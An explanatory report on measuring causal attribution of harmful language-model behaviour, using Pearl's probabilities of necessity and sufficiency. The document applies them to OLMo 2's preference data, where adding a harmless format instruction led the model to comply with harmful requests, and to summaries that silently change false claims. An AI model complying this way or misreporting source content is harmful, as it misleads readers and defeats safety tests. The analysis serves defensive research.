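# Causal attribution of harmful model behaviour to parts of training and parts of the model

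## Causes, counterfactuals and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, using billions of numerical parameters that a developer has set by training. Some of this text is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, a threat, or medical advice that would injure anyone who followed it. Causal attribution here is the attempt to find out whether a particular part of the training or of the finished network caused the harmful output. Developers want this information to decide what to repair, and courts and regulators may want it to decide whom to hold responsible.

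Most of the concepts come from outside computing. Epidemiologists and lawyers have long had to ask whether a particular exposure caused a particular person's illness. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised this question in a way that also applies to models, with some adjustment.

### How a language model is made, and what can take the blame

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that it more accurately predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, including vile text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model further on a much smaller set of example conversations that show how an assistant should answer.

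Each example in preference training has one prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before the stage began. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The grader may be a second model that imitates human judgements or a program that checks whether code runs. Developers mix and repeat these stages, and they usually save copies of the parameters along the way, called checkpoints.

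Anything in that sequence could be a cause of the harmful behaviour. A few thousand bad examples may have slipped into the fine-tuning data, a grader may have given high marks to flattery, or an entire stage may have undone the work of the one before it. The cause may also be an omission, if the developer left out safety examples that would have prevented the behaviour. All of these count as training components. An internal component is a part of the finished network, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another) or a direction in the activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes an input). An investigator who finds an internal cause may well find a training cause too, because a dataset can only cause harmful behaviour by changing something inside the network.

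### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causal Attribution Analysis for Continuous Outcomes* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) follows Pearl in dividing causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. If a survey of fifty published models found that those trained on a lot of forum text insulted users more often, that would be an association. A question about intervention is whether adding forum text to the next model's training data would lead to more insults. A counterfactual question starts from something that has already happened, such as whether a model that was trained on forum text and insulted a user yesterday would have done so without that text.

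Pearl uses a garden sprinkler to show the difference between the two lower rungs. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but they can infer neither if they turned it on themselves. The survey of fifty models is also observational. The developers who use forum text may also be the ones who spend least on safety, so a correlation between forum text and harmful behaviour would not establish that the text caused it.

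Structural causal models express this difference mathematically. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines such a model as a set of variables, a graph of which variables directly affect which, and an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a background noise term. An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. For a training run, X might be whether the developer included a certain dataset, and Y whether the model does harm. The noise terms then cover the random starting values of the parameters, the order of the training examples, and whatever else the graph omits.

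Computing a counterfactual from such a model takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and deduction. In his toy garden example, the season is uncertain, the sprinkler is on and the pavement is slippery, and the question is whether the pavement would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. Abduction uses the evidence to infer the background conditions. Because the sprinkler is on, the season is spring or summer, when it does not rain. Action sets the sprinkler to off. Deduction then runs the equations forward for the inferred season, and with no rain and no sprinkler, the pavement would have been dry. An ordinary experiment lacks the abduction step, which carries what is known about the actual case over into the imagined one.

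Statisticians developed a similar approach separately, in work that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. They give each unit, such as a patient, two potential outcomes, Y1 with the component and Y0 without it. Each equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Neyman and Rubin take these quantities as given, whereas Pearl derives them from the equations, but in both approaches we can observe only one of the two for any unit. If a patient took the drug, we observe Y1 and can never observe Y0. Likewise, if a developer trained a model on the suspect dataset, we observe Y1, but the model that the developer would have made without the dataset does not exist. Someone may later train a stand-in without the dataset, but it would come from a second run and could also differ by chance.

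Randomised experiments cannot always show whether an action caused a particular outcome, as an example from Pearl illustrates. A gambler bets on a fair coin and wins a dollar by guessing right. Either bet wins half the time, so an experiment would find that the choice of bet has no effect on the win rate. Yet if the gambler bet heads and won, the coin must have come up heads, and a bet on tails would have lost. If a dishonest bookmaker instead ignores the bet and pays out whenever the coin lands heads, the win rates are the same, but a gambler who bet heads and won would also have won by betting tails. Win rates alone cannot distinguish the two games, so one also needs to know how payouts are decided.

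### This kind of harm, or this harm here

An experiment with enough runs can show whether a kind of training tends to cause a kind of harm, but whether the training caused a particular instance of that harm is a separate question. Luo and colleagues distinguish assessing the effects of causes from inferring the causes of an effect that has already occurred, and they note that randomised experiments are enough for the first task but not the second.

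The answers can be very different. Pearl imagines someone who shoots at a person from a kilometre away. Shots from that distance nearly always miss, so they rarely kill, but if this one did, the shooter is still responsible for the death. Similarly, a dataset that causes harmful behaviour in one training run in a thousand is a minor hazard to developers in general, but it may still be the whole reason why one particular model behaves harmfully.

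Both questions are incomplete until someone specifies what the component is being compared with. For example, a developer could remove 5,000 training conversations in which an assistant gives reckless medical advice, replace them with 5,000 conversations about cooking, or rewrite each one so that the advice is careful. Each comparison will generally give a different harm rate. Rewriting will tend to make the original conversations' contribution to harm look largest, because the comparison model has been trained to be cautious. Claims about omissions depend even more on the comparison. "The missing safety data caused it" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which safety data, how much, and at what stage of training.

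Philosophers who define harm have faced the same requirement. On the most widely accepted account, an act harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues had to specify a default action before they could write this as a formula. The natural default is a placebo when judging a medicine, and the treatment prescribed by standard clinical practice when judging a doctor's negligence.

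### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

"X caused Y" can mean that Y would not have happened without X, or that X is enough to bring Y about. Pearl gives each meaning its own probability. In the notation above, with X = 1 when the component is present:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). The component was present and the harm occurred; PN is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without it.
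- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). The component was absent and no harm occurred; PS is the probability that adding the component would have produced it.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y1 = 1, Y0 = 0). This is the probability, over all cases, that harm occurs with the component and does not occur without it.

PN is the statistical form of the legal "but for" test, in which the plaintiff must show that the damage would not have occurred but for the defendant's act. In a civil case the plaintiff usually has to show that this is more probable than not, which amounts to a PN above one half. Shingaki and Kuroki, in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes in Observational Studies*, give the example of a 60-year-old man with lung cancer who worked in an asbestos textile plant. His claim for compensation depends on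 PN. A public health official who wants to know how dangerous asbestos is to healthy people who have never been exposed to it needs PS.

The same cause can have a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, or the reverse. After a fire in a room, oxygen's probability of necessity is close to 1, because nothing burns without it. Its probability of sufficiency is close to 0, because letting air into an airless room will hardly ever start a fire, since hardly any such room has a source of ignition. Striking a match has a high probability of sufficiency, because nearly every room where someone might strike one already contains oxygen and, we can assume, paper. But if faulty wiring was about to set the curtains alight anyway, the match was sufficient for the fire but not necessary.

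A language model could not produce fluent output without pretraining, so pretraining's probability of necessity (PN) is close to 1 for practically every harmful sentence a model has produced. This high value doesn't help an investigator. Pearl makes the general point that explanations based on necessity alone let in background conditions, such as the oxygen in a fire, that no one would accept as an explanation. His remedy is to consider sufficiency as well. For models, it also helps to narrow the candidate cause from pretraining as a whole, which is too broad to be useful, to something like the 40,000 pages about poisons in the pretraining text, which may be a good candidate.

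A firing squad is the standard example of a cause that is sufficient but not necessary. A court orders an execution with probability one half. If it does, the captain signals and two perfect marksmen fire together. For either marksman's shot, Pearl computes a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1 and a probability of necessity (PN) of 0. The shot would have killed the prisoner even if the court had not ordered the execution, but once the court gave the order, the prisoner would have died from the other bullet anyway. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a constant risk in any training set with thousands of similar examples.

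Two of Pearl's theorems help distinguish PN from PS. The first is that an obstacle between cause and effect lowers PS but leaves PN unchanged. For example, if a developer adds an output filter that blocks half of all harmful responses at random, the PS of the training data falls. Its PN for a harmful response that got through is the same as before, because the filter did not block that response. The second theorem is that an independent alternative cause of the same harm, such as users pasting in malicious instructions, lowers the PN of the data but leaves its PS unchanged.

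*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) describes two procedures for explaining a self-driving car's crash. The first searches for a sufficient explanation by starting with an empty track and adding the fewest obstacles that reproduce the crash. The second searches for a necessary explanation by starting with the track where the car crashed and removing the fewest obstacles that prevent the crash. In the paper's running example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing 1 and 3 together does. For a language model, the corresponding tests are adding the suspect data to a clean training set and deleting it from the actual one. An investigator who has only added the data has evidence about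 sufficiency but little or none about necessity.

Neither PN nor PS depends on the process connecting the cause to the effect. Pearl describes a lamp that either of two switches can light, wired so that turning on switch 1 disconnects switch 2 from the circuit. When both are on, anyone who has seen the wiring will name switch 1 as the cause of the light. But PN and PS are the same for both switches, because the lamp responds identically to each. This is one reason to examine a network's internal components even when retraining experiments are possible.

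### What harm rates can establish

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes many copies of a small model. A coin toss decides whether each copy's training data includes the 5,000 reckless medical conversations or 5,000 harmless ones. The laboratory then runs the same safety test on every copy and counts those that fail as harmful. Of the copies given the reckless conversations, 30 percent are harmful (p1 = 0.30), compared with 6 percent of the others (p0 = 0.06). These figures are invented and, for simplicity, have no sampling error.

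Every copy belongs to one of four types, which Shingaki and Kuroki name using terms from epidemiology. A "doomed" copy would be harmful with or without the reckless conversations, an "immune" copy in neither case, and a "causative" copy only with them. A "preventive" copy would be harmful only without them, so the suspect data protects it. PNS is the share of causative copies. The experiment does not reveal this share, because a harmful copy from the group with the reckless data could be causative or doomed, and the test result is the same for both.

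The two rates still put bounds on the causative share. Harmful copies in the group with the data are either doomed or causative, so those two shares add up to 0.30. Harmful copies in the other group are either doomed or preventive, so those two shares add up to 0.06. Subtracting the second sum from the first shows that the causative share exceeds the preventive share by 0.24. The causative share must therefore be between 0.24 and 0.30. The table gives the two extreme populations that fit the experiment.

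| Type | With the data | Without the data | Share if the data never prevents harm | Share if it prevents harm as often as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | harm | harm | 0.06 | 0 |
| Causative | harm | no harm | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Preventive | no harm | harm | 0 | 0.06 |
| Immune | no harm | no harm | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, derived the general rule by treating the problem as one of linear programming, which means finding the largest and smallest values that a quantity can take under a set of linear constraints:

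max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

From PNS the other two measures follow by division:

PN = PNS / p1 and PS = PNS / (1 − p0)

PN concerns only copies that were trained on the data and turned out harmful, so its denominator is p1. In the example, it lies between 0.24/0.30 and 0.30/0.30, or 0.80 and 1. So if a copy was trained on the reckless conversations and failed the test, the probability that it would have passed without them is at least 0.80. PS concerns only copies that were trained without the data and turned out harmless. It lies between 0.24/0.94 and 0.30/0.94, or about 0.26 and 0.32. So if a copy was trained without the conversations and passed, the probability that adding them would have made it fail is only about 0.3.

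More copies would make the estimates of p1 and p0 more precise, but they wouldn't narrow the range from 0.80 to 1, which is not a margin of error. Tian and Pearl proved that the bounds are sharp, meaning that for every value inside them, some population has that value and fits the data perfectly. Narrowing the range requires information beyond the two rates.

Both formulas rely on the coin toss, which guarantees what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, meaning that whether a copy received the data has nothing to do with how it would respond. They distinguish a weak and a strong form of this condition, and a real coin toss guarantees both. Under the weak form, the copies that got the data and those that didn't would have the same harm rate if all of them were given the data, and the same harm rate if none were. Under the strong form, the two groups also have the same mix of the four types. Dividing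 PNS by p1 requires the strong form, which can't be tested because no one can observe the types. The numerical bounds on PN and PS need only the weak form.

Researchers most often add the assumption of monotonicity, which means that the component never prevents the harm. There are then no preventive copies, so the lower bounds become exact, and in the example PN is 0.80 and PS is about 0.26. Epidemiologists know the resulting formula for PN, (p1 − p0)/p1, as the excess risk ratio. Many of them used it for years to measure attribution without stating the assumptions that justify it, a practice Pearl sharply criticises.

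Monotonicity is an empirical assumption, and it sometimes fails. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the others. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the remaining 20. Eighty percent of patients survive under either, so survival rates don't distinguish the treatments. But Treatment 1 kills no one, while 10 percent of all patients would survive untreated but die if given Treatment 2. Training data can plausibly also cause some harmful answers and prevent others. Conversations that make a model blunter may lead it to answer some dangerous questions it used to dodge, and to flatly refuse others it used to half-answer.

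Monotonicity cannot be tested directly, as Luo and colleagues point out, but data can refute it. If the component lowers the harm rate in any identifiable group of cases, it must be preventing harm in some of them. In *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose PN and PS for experiments on simulated online communities. They would look for such groups, because they regard it as a finding in its own right when an intervention helps some conversations and inflames others. An investigator who has no good argument for monotonicity should report 0.80 as a lower bound, which is normally the figure that matters in a dispute over blame.

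Galhotra and Halpern (2024) observe that a full set of equations gives PN a single value, while a model that holds only probabilities gives it a range. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* recovers a single value by assuming that the outcomes under different settings of the causes are independent of one another. Applied to the invented rates, this would make PN equal to 1 − p0, or 0.94. They note that the assumption fails when a hidden factor influences the outcome under both settings. Copies of a model have such factors. For example, an unlucky set of starting parameters may make a copy fragile whatever data it gets. The more often this happens, the more doomed copies there are and the further PN falls below 0.94.

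As a shortcut, courts hold an exposure responsible when it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is sound and errs on the side of the defendant. PN is at least 1 − p0/p1, so a doubled risk guarantees a PN of at least one half, while a smaller increase leaves open whether PN is above or below one half. Pearl works through figures on children in southern Utah and fallout from the nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 leukaemia deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure, which makes the risk 1.6 times as high. If the radiation never prevented a death and exposure was as good as random, PN is about 0.375 and PS is under two in ten thousand. Without the first condition, PN can be anything from 0.375 to 1, so failing the doubling test does not show that a family's claim is wrong. Rare harms, including the worst outputs of language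 models, usually have a PN far above their PS.

The formulas above also require the component and the harm to each be either present or absent. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove sharp closed-form bounds for causes and outcomes with any finite number of values. These bounds would cover a choice among four candidate datasets or a harm score from 1 to 5.

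### What confounding changes

Developers add refusal examples because the last version misbehaved, or remove a dataset because someone on the team had doubts about it. Because these choices aren't random, the decision and the harm may share a cause, which statisticians call confounding. Comparing models that happened to have a component with those that didn't then becomes unreliable, and can even get the direction of the effect wrong. If developers add refusal examples mainly to models that are already troublesome, a survey can find more harm in models with refusal examples even if the examples reduce it.

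With only observational data of this kind, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. More surprisingly, an experiment alone may not help. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with a lawsuit over a drug, using numbers they acknowledge are contrived. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients on the drug die and 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the manufacturer argues that the drug hardly matters. The excess risk ratio is 0.125. But in this example the plaintiff's husband chose the drug himself. In records of patients who made their own choice, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who did not take it.

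Combining the two sources gives a PN of 1. The trial shows that 1.4 percent of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. The 28 people in the records who died without taking it already make up 1.4 percent of the 2,000. They account for every death that would occur without the drug, so the two drug users who died would both have survived had they not taken it. Patients who were dying anyway had evidently avoided the drug, which the trial could not show because it assigned the drug at random.

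Under monotonicity, Tian and Pearl write PN as the excess risk ratio plus a correction for confounding, [P(Y=1 | X=0) − P(Y0=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1). The numerator is the harm rate in cases that happened to lack the component minus the harm rate that would result if every case lacked it. The denominator is the share of all cases that had both the component and the harm. When that share is small, even a slight bias in the numerator causes a large error in PN.

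Suppose that outsiders run a randomised experiment on small open models and find rates of 0.30 and 0.06, which give a PN of 0.80. The developer of the commercial product that did the harm chose its training data for reasons, rather than at random. If those reasons also affected how the product would behave, the PN does not transfer to it without further argument. Sometimes the reasons are on record, and then one can compare only models that are alike in those respects, as epidemiologists do when they adjust for age or altitude. The small models also differ from the product. Goyal and colleagues face the same kind of gap between their simulations and real communities, and they would label every estimate as conditional on the simulator. An estimate from a replica should likewise be labelled as conditional on the replica.

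### Runs, prompts and responses

In the invented example, the unit (the thing that is either harmful or not) was a training run. The same rates of 0.30 and 0.06 could instead describe prompts or single responses, and PN would then be the answer to a different question.

An evaluator can put the same 1,000 prompts to two finished models, one trained with the reckless conversations and one without. Suppose 300 prompts draw a harmful answer from the first model and 60 from the second. If both models always choose the most probable next token, each gives one definite answer to each prompt. The evaluator can then see which of the four types each prompt belongs to, and can count the causative prompts instead of using bounds to estimate their share. Goyal and colleagues make a similar observation about simulations, which researchers can rerun without the intervention, unlike a real discussion. However,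 the two models also differ because of chance variation between training runs, so the count describes only this pair. The evaluator needs several pairs to draw conclusions about the effect of the conversations.

Most deployed models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful response once and a harmless one the next time. The unit of analysis is therefore one sampled response. If 30 percent of responses to a prompt are harmful with the conversations in training and 6 percent are harmful without them, the probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a given harmful response from the model trained on the conversations would have been harmless without them. Its value depends on how one treats the random draw that produced the response.

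The definition of harm matters as much as the choice of unit. Goyal and colleagues recommend reporting PN and PS at several thresholds of severity, because a factor may be necessary for extreme outcomes but contribute little to ordinary ones.

The probability of necessity (PN) can depend heavily on whether the unit is a response or a training run. Suppose a dataset raises the share of harmful responses from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 in every run. If the unit is the response, the risk has risen tenfold, so PN is at least 0.9 for any given harmful response. If the unit is the training run, and a run counts as harmful when its model gives at least one harmful response in its first million, then practically every run is harmful with or without the dataset, and PN is practically 0. Both figures are correct, so a PN is ambiguous unless its unit is stated.

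## OLMo 2: harmful compliance traced to preference data

Few real figures are available to replace the invented 30 and 6 percent, because few developers publish what an outsider needs to measure them. An investigator who wants to retrain a model with one part of its data changed needs the data, the training code and the checkpoint from which that stage of training began. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released all three for its OLMo 2 models. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used them to trace a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, which has about seven billion parameters, to examples in its preference data. They then retrained the model to test whether those examples had caused the behaviour.

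### The behaviour

The institute first trained OLMo 2 on example conversations and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). The checkpoint saved between the two stages refuses nearly every harmful request in the tests. The checkpoint after DPO also refuses most of them when they stand alone, but it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction about form, such as a word limit or a tone of voice, even one unrelated to the harmful content.

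The effect varies greatly between prompts. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the paper from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The earlier checkpoint refused 100 times out of 100, both with and without a word limit. The later one refused every time without the limit but complied 95 times out of 100 with it. Safety tests usually present a harmful request on its own, so they would miss this behaviour, even though users often set word limits.

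To measure the average rate, Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts of this form from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and sampled 100 responses to each. A second model, GPT-5-mini, scored every response from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and a score above 50 counted as harmful. A human annotator checked 500 responses, half of which GPT-5-mini had labelled harmful, and agreed with its labels on 90.6 percent of them. This agreement is good, but GPT-5-mini labelled over 90 percent of the responses in the experiment harmless. If even a few percent of those labels were wrong, every harm rate below would be noticeably too low.

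### How the data came to reward compliance

The DPO dataset contains 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-scoring response became the accepted one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the others. If one model refused a harmful request and another carried it out well, GPT-4o could give the second a better grade. When this happened, DPO trained OLMo 2 to prefer complying, even if nobody had deliberately added a bad example to the data.

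In the pairs that the attribution method ranks highest, the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses, and the prompts often contain detailed instructions on tone and format. That may be why an added instruction triggers the behaviour, though no experiment tested this directly. Xiao and Aranguri describe the pairs as mislabelled, which is debatable for some of them. One prompt asks for a mock-medieval insult to someone called Tobi, and many people would prefer the insult to a refusal. GPT-4o's grades were inconsistent rather than uniformly permissive, since the dataset also contains many pairs in which the accepted response refuses. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, for example, the accepted response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

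### Ranking the pairs

The method compares what changed in the model's behaviour with what each preference pair would have taught it. It works in four steps.

1. Take a prompt p that the earlier checkpoint refused (response r0) and the later one answered harmfully (response r1). Run the prompt followed by r1 through the earlier checkpoint, and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the response. Do the same with r0 and subtract. The result is the behaviour-change vector, ā(p, r1) − ā(p, r0), where ā is the averaged activation.
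2. For each preference pair, run the accepted and rejected responses through the same checkpoint and subtract in the same way. This gives the datapoint vector, a rough guide to the direction in which the pair pushes the model.
3. Score each pair by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
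4. Alter the highest-scoring pairs and run DPO again from the earlier checkpoint.

The vector from a single prompt would reflect the prompt's subject as well as the behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged over 150 prompts. They had xAI's Grok write 8,000 harmful requests and kept those for which only the combination of the later checkpoint and an added instruction produced a harmful response. To check the average vector, they added it to the earlier checkpoint's activations as that checkpoint responded. Harmful responses rose from 0 to 29 percent on requests with an added instruction and hardly at all on requests without one. This shows that the vector captures this particular behaviour, but not that the pairs most similar to it produced the behaviour, so the fourth step is necessary.

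They compared the activation-vector method with two others. LESS, an established technique, uses gradients to compare the parameter changes a training pair would produce with those that would make the harmful responses more likely. The other uses GPT-5-mini to score how toxic each response is, then ranks pairs by the accepted response's score minus the rejected one's. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation vectors, $320 with LESS and $500 with the toxicity judge.

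As used here, all three methods start from a behaviour someone has already noticed. The paper also groups test prompts and preference pairs by similarity to find unexpected behaviours, and reports that this revealed the compliance problem. Goodfire's article is more cautious. It reports that the team first found the behaviour through the distinctive format of some prompts in the conversation data, and does not claim that grouping alone would have found it again.

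### Retraining on altered data

The retrained models differ in how many pairs were altered, how the pairs were chosen, and whether the pairs were removed or had their labels switched to make the refusal the accepted response. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses. With unaltered data, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
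|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Activation vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation vectors ranked highest cut the rate of harmful compliance by 63 percent, and switching their labels cut it by 78 percent. Removing 30,000 random pairs cut it by only 13 percent, so having less training data does not by itself explain the result.

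Xiao and Aranguri report no repeat runs, so each figure appears to rest on one retrained model. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points either side, come from resampling the 120 prompts and don't include chance variation between training runs. The random controls give some idea of that variation. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave 8.18 percent and removing 30,000 gave 6.67, a larger difference than the intervals suggest. Switching 12,000 random pairs, about 3 percent of the dataset, lowered the rate by a third. Either the behaviour is very sensitive to noisy labels or the runs differ a lot by chance, and only repeat runs could show which. The 2.86 percent rate is well below every random control, so the ranking very probably did find pairs that matter. But the difference between 2.86 and 3.10 percent is weak evidence that activation vectors beat LESS, especially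 because 2.86 is the best of nine results for ranked removal.

The retrained models were also tested on mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs barely changed the mathematics and instruction-following scores. It raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6.8 to 9.2 percent, but removing random pairs also raised them, to 8.8 percent. Switching the labels of the top-ranked pairs lowered the mathematics score from 72.5 to 68.2, and switching the labels of random pairs lowered it to 68.5. The drop therefore seems to come from switching 30,000 labels, regardless of which ones.

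### From the harm rates to PN and PS

For the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS), let the component be the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, the contrast their removal, and the unit one sampled response to one of the test prompts. Then p1 is 0.0763 and p0 is 0.0286. The experimenters chose the data themselves, so no developer's reasons can confound the comparison, and the bounds of Tian and Pearl apply to these two models:

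- PNS lies between 0.0763 − 0.0286 = 0.0477 and 0.0763.
- PN lies between 0.0477/0.0763 and 1, or about 0.63 and 1.
- PS lies between 0.0477/0.9714 and 0.0763/0.9714, or about 0.05 and 0.08.

If the original model gave a harmful response, the probability that it would have given a harmless one without these pairs is at least 0.63. The reported reduction of 63 percent is therefore a lower bound on PN, and equals PN only under monotonicity. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) points out that the bounds for PS follow from those for PN by exchanging presence with absence and harm with no harm. PS can therefore also be read here as the share of the filtered model's harmless responses that would have been harmful without the filtering, which is only 5 to 8 percent.

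Comparison with the random control, which left out 30,000 other pairs, holds the size of the dataset fixed. The rate of harmful compliance is 6.67 percent in that control and 2.86 percent when these 30,000 pairs are left out, so PN is at least 0.57. This is probably the fairer figure for the content of the pairs, though it also rests on one run per condition.

PS is low because the behaviour is infrequent on average across the 120 prompts, but it can still be nearly certain on individual prompts. On the prompt involving a false message about a competitor, the rate of harmful compliance rose from 0 percent before DPO to 95 percent after it. If we treat the whole DPO stage as the component, PN is 1 and PS is 0.95 for that prompt. Goodfire's team picked the prompt as an illustration, so it is not typical.

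In a later model, OLMo 3 7B, Xiao and Aranguri found harmful responses to a set of role-playing prompts 39.3 percent of the time before DPO and 70.0 percent after. These rates put PN for DPO between 0.44 and 0.87 and PS between 0.51 and 1. DPO was more likely than in OLMo 2 to make an otherwise harmless response harmful, but less likely to have been necessary for any given harmful response, because the model often responded harmfully without it. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the prompts came from a group in which DPO had already appeared to increase harmful compliance.

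### Removing a pair and reversing it

The same arithmetic gives label switching a PN of at least 0.78. But as with rewriting the reckless medical conversations, switching gives the comparison model extra training in caution that the original never had, and part of the reduction in harmful compliance comes from that. Removal is therefore a better measure of how much harm the original pairs did. Switching may still be the better way to repair the dataset, if the loss in mathematics is acceptable.

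Part of the switching effect is also unrelated to the ranking. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96 percent, nearly half of the drop from switching the ranked pairs, which lowered it to 1.66 percent. Relative to the random switch, PN for the ranked pairs is at least 0.67.

With 12,000 pairs chosen by the activation vectors, removal gave 3.30 percent and switching gave 6.33. This is surprising because switching takes away the bad lesson and also adds a good one, so it would be expected to do better than removal at every size. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs is needed to overcome the noise. They may be right, but LESS reached 2.57 percent by switching the same number of pairs, and luck is hard to rule out with one run per figure.

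Neither experiment tests whether the pairs would be enough to cause harm in another model. The PS above assumes the remaining 348,341 pairs and the earlier checkpoint are unchanged. Adding the suspect pairs to a different developer's dataset could have a much larger or smaller effect.

### Thirty thousand pairs and one pair

The 30,000 pairs make up about 8 percent of the dataset, and the bound on PN applies to them as a group. It does not imply that any single pair, such as the medieval insult, was necessary for a harmful response with a probability of at least 0.63. Removing one pair would probably change almost nothing because thousands of similar pairs would remain, just as the second marksman in the firing squad remains when the first is removed.

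The pairs in the group did not all contribute equally. Removing the first 3,000 lowered the harm rate by 2.5 points, the next 9,000 by a further 1.8, and the last 18,000 by only 0.4. Many of those last pairs may be harmless. They may also be redundant, since their effect was measured only after the worst 12,000 had been removed. With LESS, removing 30,000 pairs instead of 12,000 raised the harm rate from 3.10 to 5.78 percent. If this was not chance, the extra 18,000 included pairs that had been keeping the rate down.

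Another experiment shows that PN is not a share of the blame. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four source models whose accepted responses were most overrepresented among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, and dropped every pair containing a response from any of them. When they ranked pairs with the activation vectors, the four were two InternLM and two Gemma models, and the harm rate fell to 2.33 percent. When they used the toxicity judge, none of the four was in the first group, and the rate fell to 3.03 percent. PN is at least 0.69 for the first group and at least 0.60 for the second. These add up to more than 1, so if we take both results at face value, at least 30 percent of the harmful responses needed both groups. An investigator who had run only the first experiment might have blamed InternLM and Gemma alone. Xiao and Aranguri did not run a control that dropped four source models at random,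 and each group accounts for a lot of the data, so some of the fall may not depend on which models were dropped.

### When the component is there for a good reason

The suspect pairs in OLMo 2 were a mistake, and removing them had little downside. Safety data is harder to judge because developers add it deliberately and it does what they want, but it can also have side effects. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these. Models asked to summarise a document with a false or offensive claim often change the claim without telling the reader. For example, a summary of a paper that blames a vaccine for autism might report that the researchers found no such link. This harms anyone who needs to know what the paper claims, such as a doctor or a lawyer.

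The test uses 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair follow the same template, but one makes a claim that the model should accept and the other makes a claim that it should reject. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The faithfulness gap is the percentage of summaries that are faithful when the model should accept the claim, minus the percentage when it should reject the claim. In the published checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, another open model from the Allen Institute, the gap was 6.3 points before DPO and 26.1 after.

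Comparing checkpoints points to the training stage responsible but doesn't identify which data in that stage was responsible. Zahraei and colleagues therefore repeated Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, once with all the data and once without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-relevant. The first four rows of the table give the gap in percentage points. The last row gives an average score on separate safety tests.

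| | Fine-tuning, all data | Fine-tuning, no safety data | After DPO, all data | After DPO, no safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related documents (386 pairs) | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics (248 pairs) | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Matters of opinion (306 pairs) | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All documents | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Safety score | 88.2 | 49.6 | 80.1 | 48.4 |

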